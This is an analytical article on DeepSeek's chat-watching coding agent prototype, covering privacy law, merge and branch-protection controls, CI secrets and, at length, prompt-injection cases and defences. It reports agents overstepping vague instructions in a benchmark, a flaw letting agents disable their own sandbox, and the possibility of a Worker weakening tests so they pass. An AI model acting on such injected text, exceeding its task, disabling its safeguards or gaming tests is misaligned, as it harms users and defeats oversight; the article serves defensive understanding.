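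雷峰网's test of the prototype offers a little direct evidence that the agent sends its answers to the right thread. The agent replied to each of the five issues in the right place, without mixing them up or answering twice, and each pull request changed only the relevant file and its tests. The testers reported no private remarks in the issues that the agent could have repeated, so the test is weak evidence about whether it would include such remarks in its answers. A team could test this easily by inventing a customer, mentioning his made-up illness next to twenty made-up bug reports, and searching the resulting pull requests for his name.

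Nobody in the examples so far means any harm. A separate problem is that someone could write instructions into a message or document telling the agent to reveal private text.

### The case for letting the agent read

A team has good reasons to let an agent read its chats. The team chooses which chats it can read. Everyone in them can already read, search and screenshot the messages, and Feishu stores them anyway. Jonas's report about refunds is useful only if somebody acts on it, and busy engineers often forget such remarks. People leak things too, and an engineer in a hurry could paste Ines's whole message into a pull request.

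Some employees might prefer the agent to a human reader. A model used to scan the chat for bug reports isn't there to track who is annoyed with whom, and it doesn't gossip. Much of people's discomfort about being read comes from imagining a particular person, usually their manager, reading their messages.

This case is strongest for a chat that people use only to report faults, because an agent that fixes a fault is doing what the person who reported it wanted. The case is weaker for a general team chat, where a bug report may appear between a complaint about a customer and an explanation of why somebody was late. Colleagues reading that chat usually understand that the complaint should stay there, but the experiments give reason to doubt that the agent does.

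"The team chooses" also hides some disagreement. One administrator may have connected the agent, and most of the others may never have discussed it. A chat can include a contractor, or someone from another company, who had no say. Brandt isn't in the chat at all. The argument that colleagues all see each other's messages is fair when applied to the colleagues, but weak when applied to the people they are writing about.

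The ticket company could get most of the benefit by creating a separate chat for bug reports, naming it so that its purpose is obvious, and connecting the agent only to that. It could also make the repository private, or at least have the agent explain its changes from the code alone and link to the chat for background, which only colleagues with access to the chat could read.

### Data protection law in Europe and China

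The company's right to do any of this also depends on where it and its staff are. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable person, including a chat message with its author's name on it and a remark about a customer. Article 4 counts consulting such information as processing, so the law applies when a model reads a message, even if the agent then does nothing.

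The employer decides why and how the agent reads the chat, which makes it the "controller", the party with the main legal responsibility. Under Article 6 it needs a legal basis. Consent is a poor choice because the regulation requires it to be freely given, and an employee may not feel free to refuse. The more likely basis is the employer's "legitimate interests", which it has to weigh against the interests of the people concerned. An employer can much more easily defend having the agent read a chat meant for bug reports than having it read every conversation in the company in case somebody mentions a bug.

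Article 5 also requires the employer to collect data for a specified purpose, limit it to what that purpose requires and keep it no longer than necessary. Collecting records to check the agent's judgement therefore doesn't automatically entitle the employer to use them to judge staff. Under Articles 13 and 14, it must tell people what it does with their data, who receives it, and how long it will keep it or how it will decide that period. An employer that doesn't know how long the prototype's records last must find out or set a limit itself before it can give a proper notice.

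The information about Brandt's chemotherapy falls under stricter rules. Article 9 prohibits processing health data unless one of a short list of exceptions applies, and none of them covers making a bug report easier to understand. Article 25 is also closely relevant to the hypothetical pull request, because it requires the controller to ensure that, by default, personal data don't become accessible to "an indefinite number of natural persons" without the individual's intervention. This is hard to guarantee when an agent can freely post information from a support chat to a public repository.

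If the employer uses a hosted model, Article 28 requires a contract under which the provider handles the data only on the employer's instructions. The European Commission has not recognised China's data protection as adequate, so an employer that sends chat text to servers there would normally also need approved contract clauses and an assessment of whether they work in practice. In June 2025 Berlin's data protection commissioner concluded that DeepSeek was unlawfully transferring German users' data to China, and reported its app to Apple and Google. That case concerned the chatbot, but a company using the API would also have to consider whether its transfers were lawful.

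Article 35 requires an impact assessment before any processing that is likely to create a high risk for people. European regulators treat systematic monitoring, new technology and the weak position of employees as signs of such a risk, and this agent could involve all three. National law may add further requirements. In Germany, for example, a works council has a say in the introduction of technical systems that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance, even if the employer doesn't intend to use them that way.

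China's Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL) has many similar requirements, but it gives the employer less room because it has no general "legitimate interests" basis for processing personal information. Article 13 allows an employer to process personal information without consent if this is necessary for managing staff under lawfully adopted workplace rules or a collective contract. It is doubtful whether reading chats to find software faults counts as managing staff. An employer that shares this doubt will probably need consent, which Article 14 requires to be voluntary and informed.

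Article 17 requires the employer to tell people clearly why and how it processes their information, what kinds it processes and how long it keeps them. Article 19 limits storage to the shortest time the purpose requires. If an outside company runs the model for the employer, Article 21 requires the two to agree on the purpose, duration and protective measures, and the employer must supervise what the company does. The law classes medical information as sensitive, so Article 29 requires the employer to get a person's separate consent to process it, meaning consent to that specific use rather than a general signature on a policy.

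Article 25 of the Chinese law forbids an organisation to publish the personal information it handles unless the person has separately consented. A company in Shanghai that let the agent mention Brandt in a public pull request would probably break this rule, even if every earlier step had been lawful. The company might also be sending his information abroad, since GitHub is an American service. Rules from 2024 exempt many small transfers abroad from the formal procedures, but the exemption for small numbers of people doesn't cover sensitive information such as his illness. Article 55 requires the company to assess the effects on the people concerned before it gives personal information to a provider, publishes it or sends it abroad, so the company has to do this before anyone connects the agent to the chat.

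## What the agent may change, and who merges it

Mei's request about the refund page has passed the host's check, and the Router has given the job to a Worker. The team's lists matter much less from here, because they only control who can ask for work. The damage a Worker could do depends on its tools, its GitHub account and the computer it runs on.

### What a Worker can do

A Worker has roughly the same tools as a programmer. On its developer preview page, DeepSeek describes the standard mode of DeepSeek Harness as a full coding agent that can edit files, run shell commands, search the web and call on helper sessions. The prototype runs on the Harness, so its Workers probably have most of these tools, though a team can change the selection. The most powerful is the shell, the program that takes typed commands. A Worker needs it to run the tests, but could also use it to install software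 from the internet or delete a folder.

To fix the refund page, the Worker makes a branch, a separate version of the code where its edits don't affect anyone else. It changes the files, runs the tests, uploads the branch to GitHub and opens a pull request. If Tomas objects in a comment, the Worker can add changes to the branch, and they appear in the same pull request.

雷峰网's testers tried this on a small ordering system with six modules and twelve tests. They planted five bugs, such as rounding errors in the totals and stock that could fall below zero. They kept their acceptance tests outside the repository so the Workers couldn't write code just to pass them. All five repairs passed, and none broke an existing test. The last ready-to-merge reply came 3 minutes and 38 seconds after the testers' last comment. But each bug was in a single file. A refund fault involving the database, the payment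 service and customer emails would give a Worker many more chances to change something it shouldn't.

The agent did less well in conversation. The testers tried four kinds of interruption, including changing the instructions, cancelling the task and having someone change the work directly. The agent coped with the changes but didn't reply or ask questions. That fits DeepSeek's aim of saving attention, but it makes review harder. If Tomas writes that the rounding should happen earlier and then sees only new code, he has to work out whether the agent understood him.

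The prototype's public code also lacks the Watchdog that would oversee Workers in DeepSeek's design, according to 雷峰网. 字母榜 describes the Watchdog as a separate monitor that checks whether a task is progressing and still heading in the right direction. The testers found that the prototype's Router has command-line access, which DeepSeek's article suggests it doesn't need. They don't see this as a problem, but it means the session that reads the most chat can also run commands.

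### The agent's GitHub account and computer

Neither Pogorelec nor TechNode lists the GitHub permissions the prototype needs, but its behaviour implies that it must at least be able to read the code, upload branches, open pull requests and post comments. An account needs write access to upload a branch to a GitHub repository, and write access also lets it merge pull requests unless the team has set further rules. So the team can't use GitHub's basic access levels alone to let the agent upload branches but stop it from merging.

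A fork, which is a separate copy of the repository under the agent's own account, would avoid this. The agent could propose changes from the fork with only read access to the original. A team would have to test whether the prototype can work that way.

The agent's access may also extend beyond the one repository. The prototype fetches GitHub notifications, and GitHub has long accepted only an older type of personal access token for this. A token is a password for programs, and the older type can cover every repository its owner can reach. If Mei connects the agent through her own account, she may also give it access to the payroll system's code. 雷峰网's testers registered a GitHub account just for the agent, which seems the right choice for any team. They also gave it its own ordinary user account on the computer, to keep a person's files and passwords out of its reach.

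Each task's separate working directory gives little protection here, because a command that starts in one directory can usually read files in another if its user account has permission.

A sandbox, which confines a program to certain files or connections, gives more protection. DeepSeek lets users swap the Harness's sandbox, so the protection depends on which one the team runs and how it is set up. Some sandboxes restrict only which files a program may change, so it can still read other files and send data over the network. The team can check by putting a harmless file outside the working directory and having a Worker run one command to read it and another to fetch a web page. If both succeed, a Worker could probably also read a password file and send it somewhere. Running Workers on a separate virtual machine with no other company data on it would limit the harm.

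雷峰网 tested the prototype and concluded that clear gaps remain in how people can intervene and how it controls permissions. The testers built some of their protection themselves, so a team that only follows the installation steps may not have it.

### The "Delivery requirements" prompt

The most important action the Worker could take is merging its own change. The team relies on a prompt titled "Delivery requirements" to control this. Pogorelec reports that the prompt controls auto-merge, the GitHub setting that merges a pull request once its required checks and approvals are complete, and that the host contains no merge rules. By default, the agent leaves auto-merge off for its own account, so a person has to merge the change unless the prompt gives that job to another account.

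The default exists because GitHub credits a merge to whoever enabled auto-merge. If the agent enabled it for the refund repair, the project's history would show that the agent's account merged the change, even if Tomas had read and approved every line. If Mei enables it, the history will show her name, so when refunds go wrong in March, her colleagues can ask her why the change went in.

This rule is much weaker than the rules on who may assign work. The host enforces those rules in code, but it doesn't check whether a Worker may merge a finished change. The model has read an instruction and will probably follow it, but it might lose track of it during a long task or decide that an urgent repair is an exception. If it then tries to merge, the merge will go through as long as its account has write access and GitHub has no further rules.

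A merge rule is easier to write and maintain in a prompt than in code. The ticket company could write that corrections to the help pages may merge as soon as the tests pass, but anything that touches payments must wait for Tomas. A programmer would need some time to turn that into code, and would have to revise it whenever the files moved. It is also reasonable for DeepSeek not to build a second merge control into the host when GitHub already has one, though GitHub's control only works if the team has turned it on.

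### What branch protection adds

GitHub calls this control branch protection, and calls the newer version rulesets. The team chooses a branch, normally the main one that holds the shared code, and can require every change to it to come through a pull request, be approved by a certain number of people, and pass particular tests. GitHub enforces these conditions on its own servers, so it blocks the merge if the model ignores "Delivery requirements" and tries to merge too early.

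Branch protection also determines what auto-merge waits for. If the company requires passing tests but no approvals, a pull request with auto-merge on can enter the shared code without anyone having read it. Tests alone are a weak safeguard because the agent can change them. The Workers in 雷峰网's trial changed tests, which is good practice, since a repair should come with a test that would have caught the fault. But a Worker could also weaken a failing test so that it passes. The company can require approval from named people, whom GitHub calls code owners, for any change to the tests or the payment code.

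Tomas's approval may also go out of date. Suppose he approves the refund repair at noon, and at one o'clock the Worker rewrites half of it in response to someone else's comment. His approval still counts unless the company has set GitHub to cancel approvals when new changes arrive. A stricter setting requires approval of the latest change from someone other than the account that uploaded it. Because the agent can keep changing the code after a person approves it, a team should probably turn on both settings.

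Administrators can bypass the conditions unless the team applies the rules to them too, so the agent's account should never be an administrator. GitHub's free plan doesn't include branch protection for private repositories, so a small company on that plan has little more than the prompt to restrict the agent. GitHub can require Tomas's approval, but it can't ensure that he reads the code. If the agent opens ten tidy pull requests a day and the first fifty are fine, he may read later ones less carefully.

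### When the prompt names another account

A team may tire of merging every small correction by hand and name another account in the prompt to do it. Suppose the ticket company creates one called release-bot. The history then shows that release-bot merged the refund repair, but a colleague can learn almost nothing from that about who decided to merge it. Mei asked for the repair, someone else may have approved it, and a third person may have written the line naming release-bot in the prompt months earlier.

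The company could name Mei's account instead. This would be worse, though it looks more accountable, because the history would show that Mei merged changes she may never have seen. She could be blamed for them, or could truthfully deny merging a change that bears her name, after which nobody could rely on the record.

A second account can also weaken the approval rule. GitHub doesn't let the author of a pull request approve it, but it checks only which account is used, not who controls it. According to 钱 and colleagues, Workers in DeepSeek's design can review code as well as write it. If the agent could use both its own account and release-bot, one Worker could open a pull request and another could approve it as release-bot. GitHub would count this as an independent approval, although the same kind of model had written and reviewed the code. The company can prevent this by keeping release-bot's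 token away from the agent and requiring approval from a human code owner.

The Harness keeps a record that could help after a bad merge. DeepSeek describes a session log of everything the model sees, including its instructions and the results of its commands. The software only adds entries to this log. Someone could use it to check what the merge prompt contained that day and whether the Worker followed it. The company would still have to decide who is responsible for the result, and it would be sensible to name that person next to the account in the prompt.

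### Tests that run before anyone approves

A pull request can affect other systems before anyone merges it. Many teams use GitHub Actions to run tests automatically when someone uploads a branch or opens a pull request. The tests run the proposed code, often before anyone has read it.

Tests sometimes need secrets, such as the password for a payment provider. If the Worker has changed the refund code, GitHub Actions runs the Worker's version with whatever secrets the team has made available to the tests. The Worker could then expose a secret by mistake. For example, if it can't connect to the payment service, it might add a line that prints all its settings, which would copy the password into a log that the whole team can read. GitHub hides known secrets in these logs, but can miss one that the program has split up or encoded. If the tests have the password for the real payment system, they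 could also send real refunds.

Attackers have already used pull requests this way. In August 2025 someone opened a pull request on Nx, a popular tool for building software, with shell commands hidden in its title. An automated check ran the commands although nobody had merged the pull request. The attackers then stole the token for publishing Nx and released malicious versions.

GitHub's safeguards are strongest against outsiders. When a pull request comes from an outsider's fork, GitHub normally withholds the project's secrets from the tests and gives them only read access to the repository. In public projects, it also holds back first-time contributors' tests until a maintainer approves the run. One kind of automated check, which the attackers exploited at Nx, runs with the project's secrets even for outsiders. GitHub warns developers not to run outsiders' code in it. Since December 2025,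 GitHub has always taken the instructions for such checks from the project's default branch, so an attacker can't pick an old branch with a known weakness.

These protections do little to restrict dsh-superagent if it uploads branches to the team's own repository, because GitHub then treats its pull requests like those of a trusted colleague. The team has to add its own limits. It can put important secrets in what GitHub calls an environment and require a person to approve each use, although for private repositories this requires GitHub's Enterprise plan. It can also withhold the separate permission that the agent's token needs to edit the files that define the automated checks. The easiest measure is to give the tests a password that works only on a fake payment service.

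### What agents do with incomplete instructions

Branch protection and careful handling of secrets on GitHub do not limit the commands that a Worker runs on its own computer. Those commands take effect at once, and their safety depends heavily on whether the model recognises the limits of its task.

UnderSpecBench, a benchmark from July 2026, measures how often coding agents overstep when a harmless instruction leaves something out. Its 69 families of tasks come from DevOps, the work of running and updating software systems, and are based on documented incidents, known security flaws or the behaviour of particular tools. The 32 prompts in each family share the same environment and correct safe action, and differ only in wording. They vary in how clearly they express what the user wants, how precisely they identify the target, and how much damage a mistake could do. The benchmark has 2,208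 prompts in total.

To take an invented example, "Delete the test server named refunds-old" is hard to misread, but "Clean up the old refund stuff" could mean a server, a database or a folder, so the agent has to ask, look further or guess. The researchers scored each run by what the agent had changed, not by its own report. They separated safe successes from actions on the wrong target and actions that went beyond the task. If an agent did nothing, they recorded whether it had asked for clarification, refused or put off the decision.

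The tests covered five combinations of agent and model, using Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the open-source agent OpenCode. The agents crossed at least one boundary in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs, depending on the combination. They did much worse when the instruction left the target unclear. Signs that a mistake would be serious barely made them less willing to act, which is perhaps the most worrying result, since a careful person would slow down at that point.

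The researchers didn't test dsh-superagent, and they made many of the prompts vague on purpose, so the 60% figure doesn't predict how often a Worker would overstep in ordinary jobs. A Worker that edits code on a branch also has fewer ways to do immediate harm than an agent that manages live servers, provided the Worker's computer can't access those servers. The results are still relevant because people write vaguely in team chats. Jonas's colleagues know which refund page he means by "the old one", but a Worker may not. An agent meant to save people's attention has a reason to guess even when it should ask, and 雷峰网's testers saw it ask no questions when they interrupted it.

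The team can reduce the guessing by naming the file, the server or the order in each request, and by writing down what the agent must leave alone. But people in a hurry will still leave out details, and the agents in UnderSpecBench tended to guess when details were missing. It is safer to keep any password for the live system off the Worker's computer, so that a wrong guess can't reach that system.

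### How Copilot and Claude Code handle the same decisions

GitHub's Copilot coding agent and Anthropic's Claude Code are widely used and also turn requests on GitHub into code changes. Anthropic's GitHub Action runs Claude Code when someone mentions it in an issue or pull request. The table compares the rules in their official documentation with those of the DeepSeek prototype.

| Agent | Who can assign work | Who approves and merges |
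|---|---|---|
| dsh-superagent | Allowed users, and anyone who mentions it in an opened scope; in auto mode it may also accept other requests | People merge unless the prompt names another account; approvals depend on the repository's settings |
| Copilot coding agent | People with write access to the repository | People; Copilot can't approve or merge its own pull requests |
| Claude Code GitHub Action | People with write access, unless the team adds exceptions | People; the action can't approve pull requests or merge branches |

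By default, only people who could change the code themselves can assign work to Copilot and Claude Code. DeepSeek's prototype uses a separate list of who can assign work. Jonas may have no access to the repository, but if the team opens the support chat, he can have the agent prepare a change using its own write access. This is useful because support staff know about faults that engineers haven't seen, but the reviewer may be the first person involved who can judge the code.

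GitHub is stricter about approvals for Copilot than for an ordinary account. If Mei assigns a task to Copilot, her own approval doesn't count towards the number the repository requires, so someone else has to review the change. With dsh-superagent, GitHub treats the agent's account as the author, so if the repository requires only one approval, Mei could request a change, approve it and merge it without anyone else seeing the code. By default, GitHub also holds back the automated tests on Copilot's pull requests until someone with write access approves them, which removes much of the risk to secrets.

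Anthropic gets a similar result more simply. By default, its action uploads a branch and posts a link that a person has to click to open the pull request. That person then counts as the author and can't approve the pull request. The action's GitHub app has write permission, so whether it can merge depends partly on which commands the team lets Claude run. Anthropic doesn't allow arbitrary shell commands by default, but a team that does would need branch protection for much the same reason as a team that uses DeepSeek's prototype.

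The ticket company can come close to Copilot's approval rule with dsh-superagent by requiring two approvals on the main branch. Mei can still give one, but Tomas or someone else has to give the other. In a company with only two engineers, neither can then merge the agent's work while the other is on holiday.

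## Hostile instructions in messages and documents

The mistakes described so far, such as Mei writing a vague request or a Worker copying a customer's name into a pull request, were unintentional. But people can also write text to make an agent misbehave. In prompt injection, someone puts instructions into material that a model reads for another reason, and the model wrongly treats them as part of its job. The attacker only needs a way to get text in front of the agent, and can do this without Mei's password or access to the company's computers.

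Language models are vulnerable to this because they receive the agent's standing instructions, Mei's request and the document she links to as one sequence of text. Developers mark where each part begins and train models to give some parts more weight, but the model learns this as a tendency, and it sometimes fails. Databases had a similar problem, called SQL injection, in which someone typed a command into a form field meant for a name and the database ran it. Programmers can prevent that by sending commands and data separately. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) that language models have no such separation, and that developers may never fully solve the problem.

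Hostile instructions are especially hard to guard against in bug reports, because a good report consists largely of instructions. The Worker has to follow steps like "Put 201 tickets in the basket, pay with a voucher, then cancel" to reproduce the fault, even though a stranger may have written them. If the team told the agent never to follow instructions in a document, it couldn't do this work. So the model has to judge which instructions belong to the task, and an attacker can write hostile ones that look as if they do.

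### How hostile text reaches the agent

An outsider's words can reach the public prototype through Feishu, when Jonas pastes in a customer's complaint, or through a comment on a public GitHub project. A Worker also reads the project's files, some of which may come from outside the company. eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026) describes a demonstration by 0DIN, Mozilla's AI security programme, in which a repository that looked clean exposed Claude Code to prompt injection and put credentials at risk.

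The prototype connects only to GitHub and Feishu, but 李 lists emails and calendar reminders among the events that can reach the agent in DeepSeek's wider design. Anyone who knows an email address can write to it, so a team that connected its inbox would let strangers write to the agent directly.

Even a supplier the team trusts may send such text. KIberblick's *Alibaba-CLI schickte Agenten Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a developer whose agent had spent an hour looking up storage, databases and bills through Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool. Overnight, before 1 December 2026, several of Alibaba's servers began returning a long error message written for the agent instead of a normal answer, with a demand for the user's name and email address, the agent's task and rules, and a full list of its tools. According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents*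 (2026), the company used these prompts to counter abuse and says it will stop.

Alibaba apparently wanted to find out who was using its service, but a criminal who controlled a supplier's server could want much more. A list of allowed users wouldn't have helped the developer, because the text came from a command the agent itself had run.

Hostile text may also take effect much later. In DeepSeek's design, the Router can follow links from a new message to old threads, so a comment that did nothing in March may reach a model again in November, when Mei asks about an earlier refund problem. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) includes poisoned memory among the attacks that four research teams demonstrated on AI agents within ten days in July.

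### What the host can and can't enforce

According to Pogorelec, DeepSeek claims that nothing anyone writes can widen the agent's permissions, because the host enforces them. This seems correct for the right to assign work, since the host checks the sender's account against a list, and a stranger's account won't be on it however cleverly he words his message.

However, a Worker on an accepted task can already run commands, change code and publish text on GitHub. An attacker can try to do harm by using hostile text to make the Worker misuse these permissions, without needing to expand them.

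Computer scientists call this the confused deputy problem, after a 1988 article by the programmer Norm Hardy. Hardy described a compiler, a program that translates code, with permission to write to a folder that also held the computer's billing records. Users couldn't change the billing file themselves, but when a user named that file as the place for the compiler's output, the compiler used its own permission to overwrite it.

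The host could prevent this only by checking each action against the purpose of the task, which is much harder than checking a name against a list. The command would look the same whether a Worker that repairs refunds opened the payment settings for a good reason or because of a sentence in a stranger's document.

DeepSeek's claim also assumes that the agent can't change the host's settings. A flaw in DeepSeek Harness, the software the prototype runs on, shows that this needs checking. The Hacker News' *DeepSeek Harness Flaw Let AI Agents Disable Their Own File Sandbox* (2026) reports that hostile text could lead an agent to turn off the limits on which files it could change, without anyone's approval. OX Research, the security firm that found the flaw, compared two sessions with the same default settings. The session that used the flaw wrote to a folder outside its workspace, while the sandbox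 stopped the other from doing so. DeepSeek fixed the flaw on 27 August 2026, two months before it released the prototype, so a team mainly has to make sure its copy of the Harness isn't older than the fix.

The flaw affected the sandbox, and there is no evidence that anyone has changed the prototype's list of allowed users this way. But that list is also stored somewhere, and Workers can run commands, so a Worker may be able to edit the list if it shares a user account on the computer with the host. The team can keep the settings under a separate account and test this by having a Worker try to change a harmless line.

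DeepSeek's claim doesn't cover merging, because the host has no merge rules. The agent follows a prompt when merging, and hostile text can give it conflicting instructions.

### A bug report from outside

Suppose a concert hall that sells through the ticket company sends Mei a four-page document reporting that customers who pay with two vouchers and then cancel get only one back. The fault is real, but someone has added text meant to make AI agents reveal the company's settings or weaken its code. Mei skims the document, links to it in the engineers' chat, mentions the agent and asks it to fix the voucher problem.

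The host correctly accepts Mei's request, because she is an allowed user and wants the repair. The access check can't stop this attack, because the attacker isn't the person asking. Mei could stop it by describing the fault in two sentences and leaving out the document. Reading the document carefully is less reliable, since attackers can hide text from human readers, and Mei has little reason to read all four pages when the agent is meant to save people's attention.

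In DeepSeek's design, the Router then sees short extracts of long content and fetches the rest only if needed, so it may assign the task without reading the hostile part. This protects the Router, but the Worker will probably open the whole document. If the Router passed on only a description of the fault, the Worker would never see the hostile text, but it would also lose details it may need, such as which kinds of voucher cause the problem.

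When the Worker reads the document, the model may recognise the attack, ignore it and carry on with the vouchers. Ideally it would also warn Mei. If it follows the hostile text, the damage depends on what it can reach. If the computer holds only fake passwords, its settings contain little worth revealing. A sandbox that blocks most network connections makes it harder to send data out, but the Worker still needs GitHub, and people outside the company may be able to read what it writes there.

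The default sandbox in the affected release of the Harness would have been little help here because, according to its documentation as quoted by The Hacker News, "reads and network access are not confined."

The Worker then opens a pull request. If it has copied the settings into the description, Tomas will probably notice, but in a public repository other people can read them before he does. Automated tests may also have run the new code by then. If the Worker has instead weakened a check in the refund code, review and branch protection can still stop the change before it reaches customers, but only if Tomas recognises the problem in a change that otherwise fixes the vouchers correctly. If he knew that the task began with an outsider's document, he could ask why a voucher repair touches the login page, for example, where he might otherwise assume that Mei had asked for it.

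Other Workers have separate contexts, so they don't automatically read the concert hall's document, which should limit how far the attack spreads. But the Worker also reports to the Router, which keeps track of every task, and the report may repeat part of the hostile text. If the Worker fails to resist the attack, its summary may be unreliable too.

### Opened scopes and auto mode

In a closed chat in default mode, the attacker has to either get Mei to pass the document on or put the text where a Worker will find it. Opening a scope removes this obstacle for everyone in it. If the company opens its public GitHub issues, a stranger can write the hostile text, mention the agent and have it start work without any employee making a mistake.

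The stranger can also try more than once. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that, in one set of tests, single prompt injection attempts against its Claude Opus 4.5 model succeeded about 5% of the time, but an attacker with ten attempts succeeded about a third of the time. Newer models may do better, but a low success rate per attempt is much less reassuring when anyone can keep sending messages, particularly if the agent's public replies show the attacker how close each attempt came.

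An opened support chat is safer because the company knows who is in it. The main danger there is that Jonas forwards something with hostile instructions in it in good faith.

In auto mode, an attacker may not need to mention the agent. Suppose the company has a rule for investigating bug reports, and its support bot posts customers' emails in a chat that the agent follows. A customer's email could then become a task without any employee reading it. The filters select messages that resemble bug reports, which an attacker can easily write. DeepSeek's design article, as reprinted in 网易's *刚刚，DeepSeek公布下一代agent harness理念* (2026), describes the chats that the company's internal agent watches as public group chats. The Chinese phrase may just mean chats shared by the whole team. If the chats include outsiders, the model has to distinguish their feedback from their attacks.

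The "quietly reproduce and fix" policy would make failed attacks harder to notice, since the agent stays silent when it finds no simple repair. An attacker could post twenty false bug reports, and the chat would show no reply to any of them. A team that uses this policy should check the session logs occasionally, including those of tasks that produced nothing.

Auto mode may also let outsiders steer work already under way. In default mode, an unlisted person's comment on a pull request doesn't count as an accepted request. But the Worker may still read that comment if it opens the whole discussion to find Tomas's.

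Default mode has another gap, because a model still reads messages to assess them. If the prototype's Router assesses them, a hostile message might get it to use its command-line access even if the host never accepts a task. A team could try removing that access.

### Attacks on other coding agents and assistants

*"Your AI, My Shell"* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested such attacks on two coding assistants, GitHub Copilot and Cursor. It used 314 hostile instructions, placed in outside material of the kind that programmers add to their projects. In the worst case, the assistants carried out the malicious commands 84% of the time. The models tested are now more than a year old, and dsh-superagent might do much better or worse. But the study is a good reason for a team to be as suspicious of a downloaded project file as of a stranger's message.

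Security researchers have kept finding new variants. *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Tenet Security found a way to trick coding agents into running code an attacker chooses.

A case from April 2026 is closer to the DeepSeek prototype because it involved an agent that responds to GitHub issues. According to DoNews' *微软发现Claude Code GitHub自动化流程存在提示词注入漏洞* (2026), a short item that the site labels as machine-generated, Microsoft researchers found that a hostile issue could make Claude Code expose secret keys when it ran automatically on GitHub. The sandbox didn't cover its file-reading tool. Microsoft told Anthropic on 29 April, and Anthropic released a fix on 5 May that blocked access to sensitive locations. The fix limits the damage a hostile issue can do, even if the model still follows the issue's instructions.

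In June 2025 the security firm Aim Labs published EchoLeak, an attack of this kind on Microsoft 365 Copilot, a workplace assistant that answers questions using a company's emails and files. The attacker sent an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot, and the employee didn't have to open it or click on anything. When the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot could find the email, follow the instructions and leak other information it had access to. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said that no customers had been affected. DeepSeek's Router is meant to search old messages for useful background, so it could find an attacker's message in the same way.

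According to Reuters' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026), the Chinese group Fangcun AI found in October that DeepSeek's latest model could still follow deceptive instructions during long tasks. Fangcun AI did not test dsh-superagent.

### Defences and what they cost

The easiest defences are to warn the model about hostile text, train it to resist, or have a second model look for attacks. These probably stop many crude attempts. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks, adapting their own attacks to each one. They got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. A defence that works against a fixed list of old attacks may therefore do little against an attacker who has studied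 it.

A stronger approach is to keep trusted requests apart from untrusted data. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues did this in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) with a system called CaMeL. One model receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted material and picks out what the program needs, such as a date or an address. Ordinary software runs the program and tracks where each piece of data came from. It can then refuse, for example, to send a private file to an address that came from a stranger's email.

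The researchers tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks that includes email, banking and workplace chat. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an agent without the protection, and used nearly three times as many tokens. The protection may be worth the lower completion rate and extra tokens for an assistant that sends emails and pays bills.

Programming would probably suffer more, because CaMeL plans the steps before any model reads the untrusted material, and a programmer often can't plan a repair before reading the bug report and the code. CaMeL also can't guarantee that the information it extracts is true. If the concert hall's document misdescribes how vouchers should work, the agent may write the wrong refund rule without following any hostile command.

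DeepSeek's division into Router and Workers looks a little like CaMeL's, but DeepSeek divided the work for speed and memory. A Worker reads the concert hall's document and also has the full set of tools, a combination CaMeL avoids. The prototype separates trusted from untrusted earlier, when the host checks who is asking for work. A team can check the public code to see whether the Worker's prompt also marks outside text as untrusted. Such a label would be worth having, though it would still depend on the model following it.

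Giving the agent only the permissions it needs limits the harm when the model is fooled. The prototype's documentation describes some limits of this kind, such as working on one repository and having people merge its changes unless the prompt names another account. The separate GitHub account, the restricted computer and the fake payment password are up to the team. The company could also restrict tasks based on an outsider's document more than usual, for example by blocking network access beyond GitHub. The Worker might then be unable to download a library it needs and have to ask Mei for help, which would use up some of the time the agent was supposed to save.

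Some agents need a person's approval before they do anything that is hard to undo. 字母榜 describes Anthropic's Duet, an assistant that can read information and draft replies on its own but needs approval to send a message, make a payment, sign a document or delete anything. With DeepSeek's prototype, a person usually gives approval at the merge, after the agent has published its pull request. Earlier approval would catch more leaks but interrupt people more often, and they may start approving things without reading them.

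The programmer Simon Willison argued in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that an agent is in serious danger of leaking data if it has access to private data, reads untrusted text and can communicate with the outside. An attacker needs all three: private data to steal, untrusted text to carry instructions, and outside communication to get the stolen data out.

The security firm Invariant Labs demonstrated the combination in May 2025 with an agent connected to a user's GitHub account. The firm put a hostile issue in the user's public repository. When the user asked the agent to look at the open issues, it read the hostile one, took information from the user's private repositories and published it in a public pull request. The firm recommended letting an agent use only one repository per session. DeepSeek's prototype is built to work on one repository, which should prevent this leak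 as long as its access token doesn't cover other repositories.

But the ticket company's agent can still meet all three of Willison's conditions. It reads private conversations in Feishu and outsiders' bug reports, and it publishes pull requests in a public repository. Making the repository private would help, though a Worker with open network access could still send data elsewhere. The company could also run two installations. One would handle public GitHub issues, with no connection to Feishu and no secrets on its computer. The other would handle staff requests, with no outside documents. The second would need some care, because Jonas would have to describe customers' complaints in his own words. The agent could also no longer connect a Feishu chat with a public issue about the same fault, which is one of the main things DeepSeek designed it to do.

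## How the press described the risks

The first news reports on dsh-superagent dealt mainly with who can give it work and how much it does unasked. Although the reporters drew largely on the same DeepSeek design article and GitHub pages, different outlets could leave readers with opposite impressions of whether the agent waits for permission.

### Help Net Security on access and merging

Pogorelec covered the release on 2 November for Help Net Security, a news site for computer security professionals. The short article has one part on who can ask for work and another on who merges the results. The headline describes an agent that "watches team chats for work", but Pogorelec doesn't explain what this involves, such as which chat app the agent connects to or how many of the messages a model reads.

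In the article, Pogorelec explains how the access rules are meant to work, and is more exact than most about the default: when a request isn't explicit, the agent only records it. Pogorelec reports no vulnerability, describes no test and gives no privacy warning, though some readers may take the headline as one, especially on a security site.

Pogorelec writes, without attributing the claim to DeepSeek, that no message or quoted document can expand what the agent is allowed to do. This seems right about who may assign work. But a reader could easily take it to mean that hostile text is harmless, even though a Worker can do a lot of damage with the permissions it already has.

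### Bloomberg and The Next Web on acting unasked
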